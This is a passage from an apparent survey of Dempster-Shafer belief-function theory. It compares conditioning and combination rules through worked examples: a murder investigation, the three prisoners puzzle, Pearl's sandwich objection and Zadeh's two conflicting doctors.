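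### What the alibi does to the witness

The Bayesian with a uniform prior had reached 0.45 for each man and 0.10 for Mary. With Phil gone, Tom gets 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.818 and Mary about 0.182. The figure for Tom lies between the new belief of 0.7 and the new plausibility of 1, so the two theories may seem to agree. But the Bayesian has also changed their opinion of the witness. If the witness is reliable, Phil had a probability of 1/2 of being innocent. If not, he had a probability of 2/3. His innocence therefore counts slightly against the witness:

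P(reliable | not Phil) = (0.7 × 1/2) / (0.7 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 2/3) ≈ 0.64.

The belief function keeps this number at 0.70.

The alibi lowers the probability that the witness is reliable under any prior that gives both Phil and Mary some probability, not just the uniform one. Phil's probability of being innocent is P(Tom) / (P(Phil) + P(Tom)) if the witness is reliable and P(Tom) + P(Mary) if not, and the first expression is smaller for all such priors. The drop can be large. Someone who started with 0.89 for Phil, 0.01 for Tom and 0.10 for Mary would have assumed that a reliable witness had seen Phil. After the alibi, their probability that the witness is reliable falls to about 0.19, and their probability that Tom is guilty is only about 0.26, far below the belief of 0.7.

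The witness's reliability should stay at 0.7 if Phil was listed as a suspect through a clerical error and the investigator had judged the witness without looking at the list. A Bayesian would then start again with two suspects and give Tom a probability of 0.7 + 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.85. Dempster's rule treats Phil's alibi just like the clerical error, so it leaves the reliability at 0.7 in both cases.

Smets distinguishes generic revision, which corrects what a person took to be true of a whole class, from factual revision, which adds a fact about the case in hand. In the example of the broken circuit, learning that factory B's circuits in this machine were never pink would be generic revision, and everyone agrees that this does not change the beliefs in the two factories. The sensor's report about the broken circuit calls for factual revision. Smets also left the beliefs unchanged here, because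 nobody had picked the circuit at random. Nobody picked the killer at random from the three suspects either.

This reply answers a Bayesian who gets the 1/2 and the 2/3 by imagining a lottery, but not the more general argument, which assumes only that Phil and Mary each had some prior probability, whatever its source. To answer that argument, Smets would have to say that the investigator has no such probabilities. For a real alibi, the Bayesian seems right that the 0.7 should be lowered, though an investigator without a prior can't say how far.

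Laskey makes a similar objection without choosing a prior. In the example of the spy's report, BANANA meant "couldn't tell" under the code that had probability 1/3. Laskey changes that code so that BANANA can also mean "no attack", which doesn't change the belief function. But for a Bayesian, the word BANANA doubles the odds that the spy's report was "no attack" rather than "couldn't tell" in the original case, and triples them in the new one. The two cases therefore give different answers under any prior that leaves both reports possible. Laskey grants that someone who sees no sense in assigning probabilities to the spy's reports has no reason to accept what those probabilities would imply.

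### Conditioning a whole credal set

A person who holds a credal set can apply Bayes' rule to every probability function in it and report the lowest and highest results. Fagin and Halpern (1991), in *A new approach to updating beliefs*, show that for a belief function these bounds have a simple form:

Bel(B | A) = Bel(A ∩ B) / (Bel(A ∩ B) + Pl(A ∩ not B))

Pl(B | A) = Pl(A ∩ B) / (Pl(A ∩ B) + Bel(A ∩ not B)).

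The lower bound comes from a member of the credal set that gives "A and B" as little probability as possible and "A and not B" as much as possible. Fagin and Halpern also prove that the new lower and upper bounds are a belief function and its plausibility function.

In the murder case, Tom's lower bound is 0 / (0 + 0.3) = 0 and his upper bound is 1 / (1 + 0) = 1. Mary's bounds are also 0 and 1. Fagin and Halpern require Bel(A) to be positive, and here it is 0, but *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) extends the formula to such cases by leaving out the members of the credal set that give A probability zero. The credal set contains, for instance, a function that gives 0.7 to Phil, 0.3 to Mary and 0 to Tom, and after the alibi that function gives Mary probability 1. With these bounds, the investigator learns nothing from the testimony, although it still seems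 to be a reason to suspect Tom.

Dempster's rule can also be applied to the credal set, by keeping only the members that gave the learned proposition the highest probability and conditioning those. In the murder case, these are the members that gave Phil zero probability. They give Mary at most 0.3, so Tom ends up between 0.7 and 1, as before. In *Comment*, Augustin and Schollmeyer describe several conditioning rules this way, as bounds on particular sets of conditional probabilities, and suggest compromises between them. Seen this way, Dempster's rule seems to give a single discovery rather a lot of weight, because it discards every probability function that gave the discovery less than the highest probability.

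The Fagin-Halpern rule has its own defect, because its result can depend on whether facts are learned together or one at a time. Take four possibilities w, x, y and z, with mass 1/4 on each of {w}, {x}, {y} and {y, z}. Someone who learns at once that y and z are both false gives w exactly 1/2. Someone who first learns only that z is false gets bounds of 1/4 and 1/3 for both w and x. Applying the rule again on learning that y is false gives w bounds of 3/7 and 4/7. The first update loses the information that w and x have equal probabilities in every member of the credal set, which a belief function cannot represent. Keeping the whole credal set avoids this problem, as does using Dempster's rule.

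### The three prisoners

A well-known puzzle shows the difference between the rules more clearly. Adam, Ben and Carl are on death row, and one of them, chosen at random, will get a pardon. Adam asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die. At least one of them will, so Adam argues that the answer can't give him any information about his own chances. The guard, who never lies, says "Ben". The question is whether Adam should now think he is more likely to get the pardon.

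The guard has a choice only if Adam has the pardon. Each possibility is a pair, made up of who gets the pardon and whom the guard names, and the masses are:

- 1/3 on the set "Adam gets the pardon, and the guard names Ben or Carl";
- 1/3 on "Ben gets the pardon, and the guard names Carl";
- 1/3 on "Carl gets the pardon, and the guard names Ben".

When the guard names Ben, the mass on Ben's pardon moves to the empty set. Rescaling makes the other two masses 1/2 each. Adam's belief that he will live rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and the plausibility that he will live is also 1/2, as if he knew his chances exactly.

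For a Bayesian, everything turns on the probability d that the guard names Ben when Adam has the pardon:

P(Adam lives | guard names Ben) = d / (1 + d).

If the guard chooses fairly, d = 1/2 and Adam's probability stays at 1/3. If d could be anything from 0 to 1, his probability could be anything from 0 to 1/2, which is the interval the Fagin-Halpern formula gives.

Gong and Meng also consider the geometric rule, which Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti proposed as an alternative to Dempster's. It keeps only the focal sets that lie wholly inside the learned proposition A. In Pearl's terms, the geometric rule gives the probability that the evidence proves B given that it proves A, whereas Dempster's rule adds A as a new axiom. Under the geometric rule, Adam has no chance of a pardon, because only Carl's pardon implies that the guard names Ben.

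| Rule | Tom guilty, after Phil's alibi | Adam lives, after the guard names Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.7 to 1 | 1/2 |
| Conditioning the credal set | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1/2 |
| Geometric rule | undefined | 0 |
| Bayes, with a uniform prior or a fair guard | 0.818 | 1/3 |

Fagin and Halpern explain where the 1/2 comes from. Dempster's rule gives the right answer if the guard says "Ben" whenever that is true, so that d = 1. But the rule also gives Adam 1/2 if the guard says "Carl", which is right only if the guard says "Carl" whenever that is true. If Adam is pardoned, both names are true and the guard can give only one, so, as Gong and Meng point out, no guard could have both habits. If Adam plans to use Dempster's rule whichever name he hears, he is therefore relying on two assumptions that can't both hold.

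The credal-set answer also needs care, because the intervals for the two names are connected. Adam gets the interval from 0 to 1/2 for either name, but a guard whose habits make Adam's probability 1/2 after "Ben" would make it 0 after "Carl". If Adam forgets this, he may think both answers could be good news.

He can still make a good decision without knowing d. Suppose the guard offers to let him swap fates with Carl. Carl's chance after "Ben" is at least 1/2 and Adam's is at most 1/2, so swapping can't hurt him under any of these rules. (This is the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant may switch doors.)

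### A belief that rises whatever one learns

Pearl uses the puzzle to argue against updating beliefs by Dempster's rule. If someone would believe A to one degree on learning B, and to another on learning not-B, their present belief in A should lie between the two. Adam violates this principle, because his belief is 1/3 now but he knows it will be 1/2 whichever name he hears. Pearl calls this the spoiled sandwich, and warns that such a person would spend resources on useless information or might just daydream about receiving it. For example, a prisoner content to wait for the verdict might decide to escape as soon as the guard gave either name.

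The problem can arise without the rescaling that raised Adam's belief after a third of the mass had disappeared. In another example from Pearl, no mass disappears. Paul will win $1,000 if Peter correctly guesses whether a sandwich is ham or turkey, and Peter guesses by tossing a fair coin. Half the mass goes on "Peter guesses ham" and half on "Peter guesses turkey". Neither set implies that Paul wins, so his belief in winning is 0. Learning which sandwich it is raises that belief to 1/2, whether it is ham or turkey. Paul rightly objects that his chance must already be 50%, since it will be 50% in either case.

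Pearl attributes this to what Bel measures, the probability that a statement can be proved. Adding either fact as an axiom makes a proof possible, though a different one each time. But the masses also omit Paul's knowledge that the coin is independent of the sandwich. No belief function can include this fact while leaving him ignorant about the filling. To give "win" and "lose" a belief of 1/2 each, every focal set would have to lie inside one of them. Every focal set would also have to lie inside one of Peter's two guesses. Only single combinations such as "Peter guesses ham and it is ham" meet both conditions, and putting masses on those amounts to having an opinion about the filling. So the initial 0 described Paul's knowledge poorly, and the 1/2 that follows describes it well.

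Conditioning every distribution in the credal set never violates Pearl's principle. If A has probability at least x under every distribution after conditioning on B, and also after conditioning on not-B, then it has probability at least x under every distribution before conditioning. But Pearl finds the resulting intervals too wide to be much use in practice.

Gong and Meng sort the possible surprises into three kinds. In contraction, the interval for A narrows whatever one learns, as happens to Paul. In dilation, it widens whatever one learns, as when Adam conditions a credal set and goes from exactly 1/3 to the interval from 0 to 1/2. In sure loss, the whole interval moves above or below where it was whatever one learns, as when Adam uses Dempster's rule. The name "sure loss" comes from betting, because someone who used these numbers as prices before and after learning would accept bets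 that together lose money.

They prove that conditioning the credal set never produces contraction or sure loss. However, it gives the widest intervals of the three rules, and if A starts with belief 0 and plausibility 1, A keeps those values after conditioning on any B with positive belief. Dempster's rule can narrow A's interval in this case, but it can incur sure loss. The geometric rule can also incur sure loss, and it cannot narrow the interval.

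Dempster's rule and the geometric rule can even respond in opposite ways to the same information. Gong and Meng imagine an election poll in which some voters reveal their party, their candidate, both or neither, so that support for Clinton lies between 0.30 and 0.70. Learning a voter's party, whichever it is, changes the interval as follows:

| Rule | Interval for Clinton |
|---|---|
| Conditioning the credal set | 0.17 to 0.83 |
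| Dempster's rule | 0.29 to 0.71 |
| Geometric rule | 0.33 to 0.67 |

Whenever learning whether B is true dilates A under either Dempster's rule or the geometric rule, it contracts A under the other.

Gong and Meng recommend asking what the message means, and they illustrate this with an example from Andrew Gelman. A boxer fights a wrestler, nobody knows anything about their chances, and somebody tosses a fair coin. A witness reports that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. Dempster's rule gives the boxer a probability of exactly 1/2. Conditioning the credal set allows any probability between 0 and 1 for the boxer's win, and also for heads, whose probability had been 1/2. If the witness only saw that the two results matched, the wide interval is reasonable, because nothing excludes a link between the fight and the coin. If the witness knows that the coin decides the fight,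 the boxer's chance is 1/2 and Dempster's rule is right. In that case the witness is adding a law to the model rather than reporting an outcome the model already allowed.

Gong and Meng connect this with a point Shafer made in 1985, that conditioning makes sense only with a protocol, which specifies what one could have learned as well as what one did learn. That seems the best explanation of the prisoners' puzzle, where the missing protocol is the guard's rule for choosing a name. Shafer's point also helps with Phil's case. An investigator who checked his alibi because his name came first on the list followed a different protocol from one who checks only the alibis of people who seem innocent, and the two may have to draw different conclusions about the witness.

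Not everyone is so pessimistic about the rules. Wheeler, in *Moving Beyond Sets of Probabilities*, replies that the theory of lower previsions, which extends lower probabilities from events to uncertain quantities, already avoids all these anomalies except dilation. Liu and Martin (2021), in *Comment*, make a similar claim for their inferential models, which also use belief functions for statistical inference but avoid sure loss. Shafer (2021), in *Comment*, sides more with Gong and Meng and thinks the history of updating helps explain its limits.

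### When the evidence fits every suspect to some degree

An alibi rules Phil out completely, but most evidence is less decisive. Suppose only Tom and Mary are suspects, nobody has testified, and the investigator finds a large boot print. The print would be there with probability 0.8 if Tom did it and 0.2 if Mary did. A Bayesian multiplies these likelihoods by a prior. Smets's generalized Bayesian theorem does not need a prior, because it can use the vacuous belief function instead.

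The theorem treats the two likelihoods as independent chances. With probability 0.8 the evidence is compatible with Tom's guilt, and with probability 0.2 it is compatible with Mary's. There are four cases:

| Compatible with | Mass goes to | Mass | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom only | {Tom} | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.762 |
| Mary only | {Mary} | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.048 |
| Both | {Tom, Mary} | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.190 |
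| Neither | ∅ | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | – |

In general, before rescaling,

Pl(H | x) = 1 − Π (1 − Pl(x | h)), multiplied over every hypothesis h in the set H,

where x is the observation. For a single hypothesis with an ordinary probability of producing x, this is just the likelihood. The input may also be a belief function, so the investigator could say that Tom would leave such a print with a probability of at least 0.6 and at most 0.9. Cuzzolin calls a family of such inputs a belief likelihood function. If the investigator does have prior probabilities, combining them with the result gives the ordinary Bayesian answer. With 1/2 for each suspect, Tom gets 0.8.

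Being able to start from ignorance and still learn something is a real attraction, and conditioning a credal set does not allow it. But the 0.762 depends on multiplying 0.8 by 0.8, which assumes that whether Tom would have left the print is independent of whether Mary would have. Only one of them did it, so no observation could test that assumption. Pearl's complaint also applies, because belief in Tom's guilt rises from 0 whether there is a large print (to 0.762) or not (to 0.048).

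Another problem is that irrelevant details change the answer. Suppose the investigator's notes also record that a fair coin, tossed at the station, landed heads. This halves both likelihoods, to 0.4 and 0.1, and the rescaled masses become about 0.783 for Tom, 0.130 for Mary and 0.087 for the two together. After ten recorded tosses, almost no mass is left on the pair, and Tom and Mary have very nearly 0.8 and 0.2, the probabilities a Bayesian with a uniform prior would assign. Since any real observation has endless irrelevant details, the method avoids a prior only if somebody decides which details to leave out.

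Shafer's book gives a method without this weakness. It sets the plausibility of each hypothesis to its likelihood divided by the largest likelihood, so only the ratio between likelihoods matters. For the boot print this gives mass 0.75 to Tom and 0.25 to the pair, however many coins the police toss. But the method can give different beliefs when observations are assessed together than when they are assessed separately, as Seidenfeld (1981) shows in *Statistical Evidence and Belief Functions* with an example from Shafer. A bent coin lands heads with a chance of either 0.9 or 0.3, and two tosses give one head and one tail. Treated as a single observation, the tosses have likelihoods of 0.09 and 0.21, so the 0.3 hypothesis gets belief 4/7 and the 0.9 hypothesis gets none. If each toss is assessed separately and the results are combined by Dempster's rule, the 0.3 hypothesis gets belief 6/9 and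 the 0.9 hypothesis gets 2/9.

Shafer regards the second answer as more sensitive to the conflict between the tosses. Seidenfeld replies that anyone could produce as much conflict as they liked by dividing the same data into more and more overlapping summaries. The generalized Bayesian theorem avoids this problem, because Smets designed it so that independent observations give the same result whether they are analyzed together or separately, but it has a fault that Shafer's method avoids.

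Seidenfeld's main objection applies to both. He welcomes non-additive beliefs, which he would interpret as bounds on a set of probabilities, but wants to keep Bayesian conditioning. His example uses the errors of two measuring instruments, but two coins can show the same problem. Each coin is fair, and either they always match or they always differ. Seeing one coin gives no information about which is true, so under Shafer's method each toss gives a vacuous belief function, and combining two of those gives another. But anyone who sees both coins knows whether they match. A Bayesian can look at the coins one after the other, because the probability of the second result depends on the first. A user of belief functions has to treat the two tosses as one observation, and can know to do this only after noticing that the tosses depend on each other.

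## Combining separate bodies of evidence

Suppose that Phil has no alibi after all, and that another witness, a neighbour who saw the killer, says the killer was left-handed. Tom and Mary are left-handed and Phil is not. The investigator judges the neighbour 0.6 reliable, and so assigns mass 0.6 to {Tom, Mary} and 0.4 to Ω. For the witness who said that the killer was a man, the investigator still assigns 0.7 to {Phil, Tom} and 0.3 to Ω.

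### Multiplying masses and intersecting sets

Dempster's rule pairs every focal set of one mass function with every focal set of the other, multiplies their masses, and gives the product to the intersection of the two sets:

m₁₂(A) = Σ m₁(B) × m₂(C), over all B and C with B ∩ C = A.

| | Neighbour reliable: {Tom, Mary}, 0.6 | Neighbour unreliable: Ω, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Witness reliable: {Phil, Tom}, 0.7 | {Tom}: 0.42 | {Phil, Tom}: 0.28 |
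| Witness unreliable: Ω, 0.3 | {Tom, Mary}: 0.18 | Ω: 0.12 |

Neither testimony alone supports Tom's guilt in particular. If both are reliable, though, the killer is a left-handed man, so belief in Tom's guilt is now 0.42. Tom's plausibility is 1, Phil's is 0.40 and Mary's is 0.30. The investigator can add further testimonies in any order and get the same result, and a vacuous testimony changes nothing.

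The rule is simplest in terms of commonality. An intersection contains A exactly when both of the original sets contain A, so

Q₁₂(A) = Q₁(A) × Q₂(A).

For {Phil, Mary} this gives 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, which is the mass on Ω, the only remaining focal set that contains both.

The two testimonies are compatible, so the empty set has no mass. Suppose instead that the neighbour says the killer had red hair, and Mary is the only redhead. The sets {Phil, Tom} and {Mary} do not overlap, so the empty set gets 0.42, with 0.28 on {Phil, Tom}, 0.18 on {Mary} and 0.12 on Ω. Shafer divides the other masses by 1 − κ, where κ = 0.42 is the conflict, which gives about 0.48 for {Phil, Tom}, 0.31 for {Mary} and 0.21 for Ω, while Smets again does not rescale.

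Pearl interprets the division as conditioning on the assumption that the pieces of evidence do not contradict each other. This is reasonable for witnesses, since two reliable witnesses can't contradict each other, but not for planning a construction project, where the "evidence" consists of the chances that various resources will be unavailable. A contradiction then means that the builders cannot meet all their constraints. This may well happen, but the division excludes that possibility from the result.

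### What makes evidence distinct

The 0.42 on Tom comes from multiplying 0.7 by 0.6, which is correct only if the two witnesses' reliabilities are independent. Such bodies of evidence are usually called "distinct". Smets admits that the concept is ill-defined, and *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2007) cites Dempster's own remark that its real-world meaning is hard to describe. The general idea is that no elementary item of evidence should be counted twice. Two random samples with no members in common are distinct, but the opinions of two people with overlapping experience are not.

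Suppose both witnesses were looking through the same fog, so that if one was mistaken the other probably was too. The probability that both are reliable could then be as high as 0.6. If instead one tended to be right when the other was wrong, it could be as low as 0.3. Belief in Tom's guilt equals this probability, so an investigator who knows nothing about the dependence can only place it between 0.3 and 0.6. *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* generalises Dempster's rule by allowing any joint assignment of mass to pairs of sets that agrees with the two original mass functions. Dempster's rule is the special case in which the joint masses are products of the original masses.

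Counting one report twice is an extreme case of dependence. Suppose the file contains the witness's statement that the killer was a man, and also a newspaper article that repeats it. Treated as distinct, the two documents give a belief of

1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91

that a man did it. A third copy would raise the belief to 0.973. It should have stayed at 0.7, because if the witness was unreliable then all the copies are worthless together.

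Double counting may be harder to notice when some of the evidence has already been combined. In an example from Smets, one colleague has combined the testimony of witnesses 1 and 2, another has combined that of witnesses 2 and 3, and you receive only their conclusions. Suppose all three witnesses report a man, with reliabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5. The belief should be 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.925, but combining the colleagues' conclusions gives 0.9775 because it counts witness 2 twice. If you know what witness 2 contributed, you can remove the extra copy by dividing the combined commonalities by those of witness 2's testimony, as Denœux explains. If you don't know the extent of the overlap, you can use the "cautious" rule, which rests on the least-commitment principle.

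Bayesians have the same problem, since they may multiply likelihoods only if the pieces of evidence are independent given each hypothesis, and must avoid counting a shared prior twice. Suppose two doctors both start with a probability of 0.2 that a patient has an infection, and each reaches 0.5 after a separate test. Each test has multiplied the odds by 4, so the two together should raise them from 1:4 to 4:1, a probability of 0.8. Dempster's rule, applied to the doctors' final probabilities, gives 0.5. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) derives the correct formula for reports of this kind, which divides the product of the doctors' odds by the prior odds once. A user of belief functions can avoid the mistake by representing each test on its own, without the doctor's prior. The Bayesian approach has the advantage here that independence is exactly defined, and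 someone who knows how the evidence is dependent can include that in the model.

### Pearl's charge that likelihoods suffice

Pearl argues that likelihoods can be used to combine evidence just as well as belief functions. His method treats the suspects' plausibilities as likelihoods, as Halpern and Fagin did with the witness's testimony. The testimony gives Phil, Tom and Mary likelihoods of 1, 1 and 0.3, and the neighbour's remark about left-handedness gives them 0.4, 1 and 1. The products are 0.4, 1 and 0.3. With a uniform prior, the final probabilities are about 0.24, 0.59 and 0.18.

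Combining the prior with both mass functions by Dempster's rule gives exactly the same probabilities, as it would for any prior and any belief functions. Someone who has a prior therefore needs only one number per suspect, rather than masses on sets.

The masses contain more information than the plausibilities. If the two witnesses' reliabilities are as closely linked as they can be, the masses are 0.6 on {Tom}, 0.1 on {Phil, Tom} and 0.3 on Ω. These give the same three plausibilities, but a belief in Tom's guilt of 0.6 instead of 0.42. Pearl asks where anyone uses this difference, since it disappears once a prior is introduced.

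Someone without a prior uses the belief function whenever they report a degree of belief, and Smets uses it to construct probabilities for betting. So Pearl's objection seems decisive against using belief functions as a preliminary to a Bayesian calculation, at least as far as the arithmetic goes, but it has little force against people who think they have no prior to combine with the evidence.

Pearl concedes that belief functions may be a natural way for people to describe evidence. Someone who says "I think B is true, but I'm only 20% sure" usually wants to make the listener more confident of B, not to lower the listener's probability to 0.2. A mass of 0.2 on B, with the rest on Ω, has this effect. In Bayesian terms, it is equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 in favour of B.

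### Zadeh's two doctors

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory. Two doctors examine a patient who has meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. Doctor 1 gives meningitis 0.99 and a tumour 0.01. Doctor 2 gives concussion 0.99 and a tumour 0.01. The products are:

| | Doctor 2: concussion, 0.99 | Doctor 2: tumour, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1: meningitis, 0.99 | ∅: 0.9801 | ∅: 0.0099 |
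| Doctor 1: tumour, 0.01 | ∅: 0.0099 | tumour: 0.0001 |

The conflict is 0.9999. The remaining mass of 0.0001 is all assigned to the tumour, and dividing it by 1 − 0.9999 gives 1. Dempster's rule therefore makes the tumour certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

The rule makes the tumour certain whenever both doctors give it a positive value, whether 0.1 or one in a million. If either doctor gives it exactly 0, the rule is undefined.

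Zadeh and Ralescu (2013), in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, attribute the problem to normalisation, which they consider especially doubtful when all the masses are on single possibilities, as they are here. Zadeh (1986), in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, models the theory as a way of retrieving information from a relational database, and conjectures from this model that some bodies of evidence cannot be combined at all. Yen (2013), in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, replies with a different relational model, in which masses are conditional and the conjecture does not restrict Dempster's rule. The question remains whether the answer about the tumour is wrong.

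A Bayesian reaches the same answer. If the doctors' numbers are likelihoods, their products are 0.99 × 0 for meningitis, 0 × 0.99 for concussion and 0.01 × 0.01 for a tumour. The posterior probability of a tumour is therefore 1 under any prior that gives it a positive probability. Doctor 1 ruled out concussion and Doctor 2 ruled out meningitis, so if both are right, only a tumour is left.

The comparison shows that the problem is not peculiar to Dempster's rule, but the rule's results are still only as reliable as the zeros supplied to it. Bayesians commonly advise against giving zero probability to anything that could be true, and the example shows why. If each doctor moves just 0.01 from their preferred diagnosis to the one their colleague prefers, the combined probability of a tumour falls from 1 to 0.005, while meningitis and concussion rise from 0 to about 0.497 each.

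Shafer's own theory has a way to soften such reports, called discounting. If a source has a probability α of being unreliable, one multiplies all its masses by 1 − α and adds α to the mass on Ω:

m′(A) = (1 − α) m(A) for A ≠ Ω, and m′(Ω) = (1 − α) m(Ω) + α.

The investigator did the same with the witness, whose statement that a man did it had mass 1 before the investigator allowed for unreliability. With α = 0.1 for each doctor, Dempster's rule gives about 0.47 each to meningitis and concussion, 0.01 to a tumour and 0.05 to Ω. This is a sensible summary of two doctors' conflicting opinions, and it is not very sensitive to α, since a discount of only 1 per cent still leaves the tumour at about 0.015.

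Discounting is the best of the replies, because nobody should regard either doctor as infallible. But it requires the user to judge the sources' reliability before combining them, and Dempster's rule provides no way to do that. If the user picks a discount only after seeing that the doctors conflict, in order to get an acceptable answer, the rule no longer determines the conclusion.

### Leaving the conflict on the empty set

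Smets (2013), in *The Nature of the unnormalized Beliefs encountered in the Transferable Belief Model*, writes that examples like Zadeh's led him to give up normalisation after a conversation with Zadeh and the computer scientist Ronald Yager in 1980. Without normalisation, the tumour has belief 0.0001 and the empty set has mass 0.9999, a clear warning that something is wrong with the evidence. He also argues that plausibility is the most support a proposition could ever have, so new evidence should not raise it. Normalisation does raise it, taking the tumour's plausibility from 0.01 to 1. He acknowledges that this argument depends on his definition of plausibility.

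Mass on the empty set can also mean that the list of possibilities is incomplete. Smets calls allowing for this the open-world assumption. Mass that belongs to a possibility nobody listed ends up on the empty set. In the murder case, the witness said "a man" and the neighbour said "red hair". One of them may be wrong, or the killer may be a red-haired man whom the investigator never considered. The mass on the empty set is 0.42 in both cases, so the investigator can't use it to decide whether to recheck the testimony or the list of suspects. If the neighbour had said "a woman", no additional suspect could have reconciled the testimonies.

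Dezert, Tchamova and Han give an example where this warning is useful in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*. One doctor divides all the mass between {meningitis} and {meningitis, concussion}. A colleague puts some mass on {meningitis, concussion}, some on a tumour and the rest on Ω. After normalisation, the result is the first doctor's report, however much mass the colleague put on the tumour. This is again due to a zero, because the first doctor excluded a tumour and the colleague has no evidence to separate the other two diseases. A Bayesian who had excluded a tumour would ignore the colleague too, but strong evidence for a tumour ought to raise doubts about the doctor who excluded it. Smets's version records the disagreement as mass on the empty set, which Shafer's version removes by normalising.

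However, the doctors can't choose a treatment from a warning alone. Smets divides the masses by 1 − m(∅) to get betting probabilities, so if the doctors must act on their reports as they stand, the tumour again gets probability 1. Smets would have them first discount or drop the less reliable report, and he grants that resolving the conflict takes information from outside the model. His reply therefore depends on the same judgement of reliability as discounting does.

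### Other rules

Many authors have instead changed what happens to the conflict. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting*, divide the proposals into those that modify the rule and those that reweight or average the sources beforehand. Applied to Zadeh's doctors, some of the main ones give these masses:

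| Rule | Treatment of conflicting products | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster, normalised | discard and rescale | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Dempster, after 10% discounts | discard and rescale | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.05 on Ω |
| Smets | leave on ∅ | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 on ∅ |
| Yager | move to Ω | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 on Ω |
| Dubois and Prade | move to the union of the two sets | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 on {meningitis, concussion}, 0.0099 on each other pair |
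| PCR6 | divide between the two sets in proportion to their masses | 0.4999 | 0.4999 | 0.0003 | – |
| Averaging | none arise | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | – |

All the alternatives avoid certainty about the tumour, but many give results that depend on the order in which the evidence is combined. Suppose two distinct witnesses, each 0.7 reliable, say that a man did it, and the neighbour, 0.6 reliable, mentions red hair. Under Yager's rule, the belief that a man did it is 0.364 if the two witnesses' evidence is combined first, but 0.658 if the neighbour's evidence is combined second, between theirs. Dempster's rule gives 0.80 in any order. Averaging doesn't increase belief when distinct witnesses agree, so two at 0.7 still give only 0.7.

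Denœux also describes the disjunctive rule, which always takes unions instead of intersections. It suits someone who knows that at least one of the sources is reliable, but not which. For Zadeh's doctors, it gives the same masses as the rule of Dubois and Prade. Its caution can lose useful information. In the murder case, {Phil, Tom} and {Tom, Mary} together cover all the suspects, so combining the two testimonies leaves the investigator in total ignorance.

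Some people choose a rule for practical reasons. *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* (2026) uses Yager's rule because dividing by 1 − κ makes training unstable when κ is close to 1. Programmers can prevent this by setting a minimum for the divisor, but that minimum has no meaning in terms of belief.

Dezert and colleagues tried to settle the matter by experiment. They designed a circuit in which each doctor is represented by a branch that supplies current to three lamps in the proportions 0.9, 0.1 and 0. With both branches on, the lamps receive 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 of the current, which matches averaging and is close to the PCR6 result. They conclude that nature does not follow Dempster's rule. But currents add when the branches join, so the circuit was bound to produce an average. A patient has only one of the three diseases, and nothing in the circuit represents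 a doctor being wrong about which one.

### Whether a principle chooses among the rules

Several authors have derived Dempster's rule from more general conditions. Smets extends his argument for Dempster's conditioning, which assumed that new evidence only moves mass from a set to its subsets. He adds the requirement that the order of the evidence should not matter, and derives the unnormalised rule as the most general way of combining evidence that includes conditioning. *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule* (2013) shows that two assumptions, one about Bayesian conditioning, uniquely determine the normalised rule. Pichon and Denœux (2010), in *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination*, derive the unnormalised rule from the least-commitment principle.

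These derivations give good reasons to prefer Dempster's rule to an arbitrary repair such as Yager's when the sources are reliable and distinct, but they can't show that the sources meet those conditions. For example, Smets's premise that mass moves only to subsets excludes the disjunctive rule, which is the right rule when one of the sources may be unreliable and nobody knows which. According to *Evidential Information Fusion on Possibilistic Structure* (2026), most rules designed to manage conflict still work within the framework of Dempster's rule, even when its assumptions about the sources have failed.

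Tammet and colleagues take the opposite approach and ask, for each rule, what situation would make it correct. They consider two reports about a yes/no question. Averaging is correct if each report answers a different reading of the question and the two readings are equally likely to be intended. Multiplying the odds is correct if the reports come from independent evidence about the same question and both started from a probability of 1/2.

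In the simulation of Dempster's rule, one source supports a claim and another opposes it, and each independently has some chance of having decisive evidence. They can't both have it, so the simulation discards every case in which they do. When the chance was 0.8 for the supporting source and 0.3 for the opposing one, the claim had decisive support in 0.736 of the remaining cases, and Dempster's rule gives 0.737. If both chances are close to 1, the simulation discards almost every case, so the result depends on the few that remain, as it does with Zadeh's doctors.

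The researchers also measured the cost of a mismatch by letting each rule set the stakes in repeated bets, with gains in bits per round (one bit doubles the bettor's money):

| Situation | Averaging | Multiplying odds |
|---|---|---|
| Two readings of a question, one intended | +0.060 | −0.025 |
| Independent evidence about one question | +0.326 | +0.415 |

The same reasoning applies to the doctors. Averaging is correct if a clerk has mixed up two patients' files, so that only one doctor's report is about this patient and each report is equally likely to be the right one. If both doctors examined this patient, made independent observations and were right to exclude what they excluded, the tumour is certain. The numbers 0.99 and 0.01 are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only the numbers can be right in both.

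The size of the conflict doesn't show which explanation is true either. Two doctors who each give 0.5 to meningitis and 0.5 to concussion agree completely, yet their conflict is 0.5. Li and colleagues criticise the measure for ignoring how the masses are spread over larger sets, and propose one that takes this into account. They also weight each source by its past performance in similar cases. On 16 datasets, with decision trees as the sources, their method had a better average rank than eight other belief-function methods and three standard machine-learning ones. Removing the performance weights worsened the results more than removing any other component. The experiments test a whole classification system rather than a rule of combination, but they support the view, which Smets and the defenders of discounting both had to concede, that resolving a conflict takes knowledge about the sources.

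## The pignistic transformation: from belief to betting probabilities

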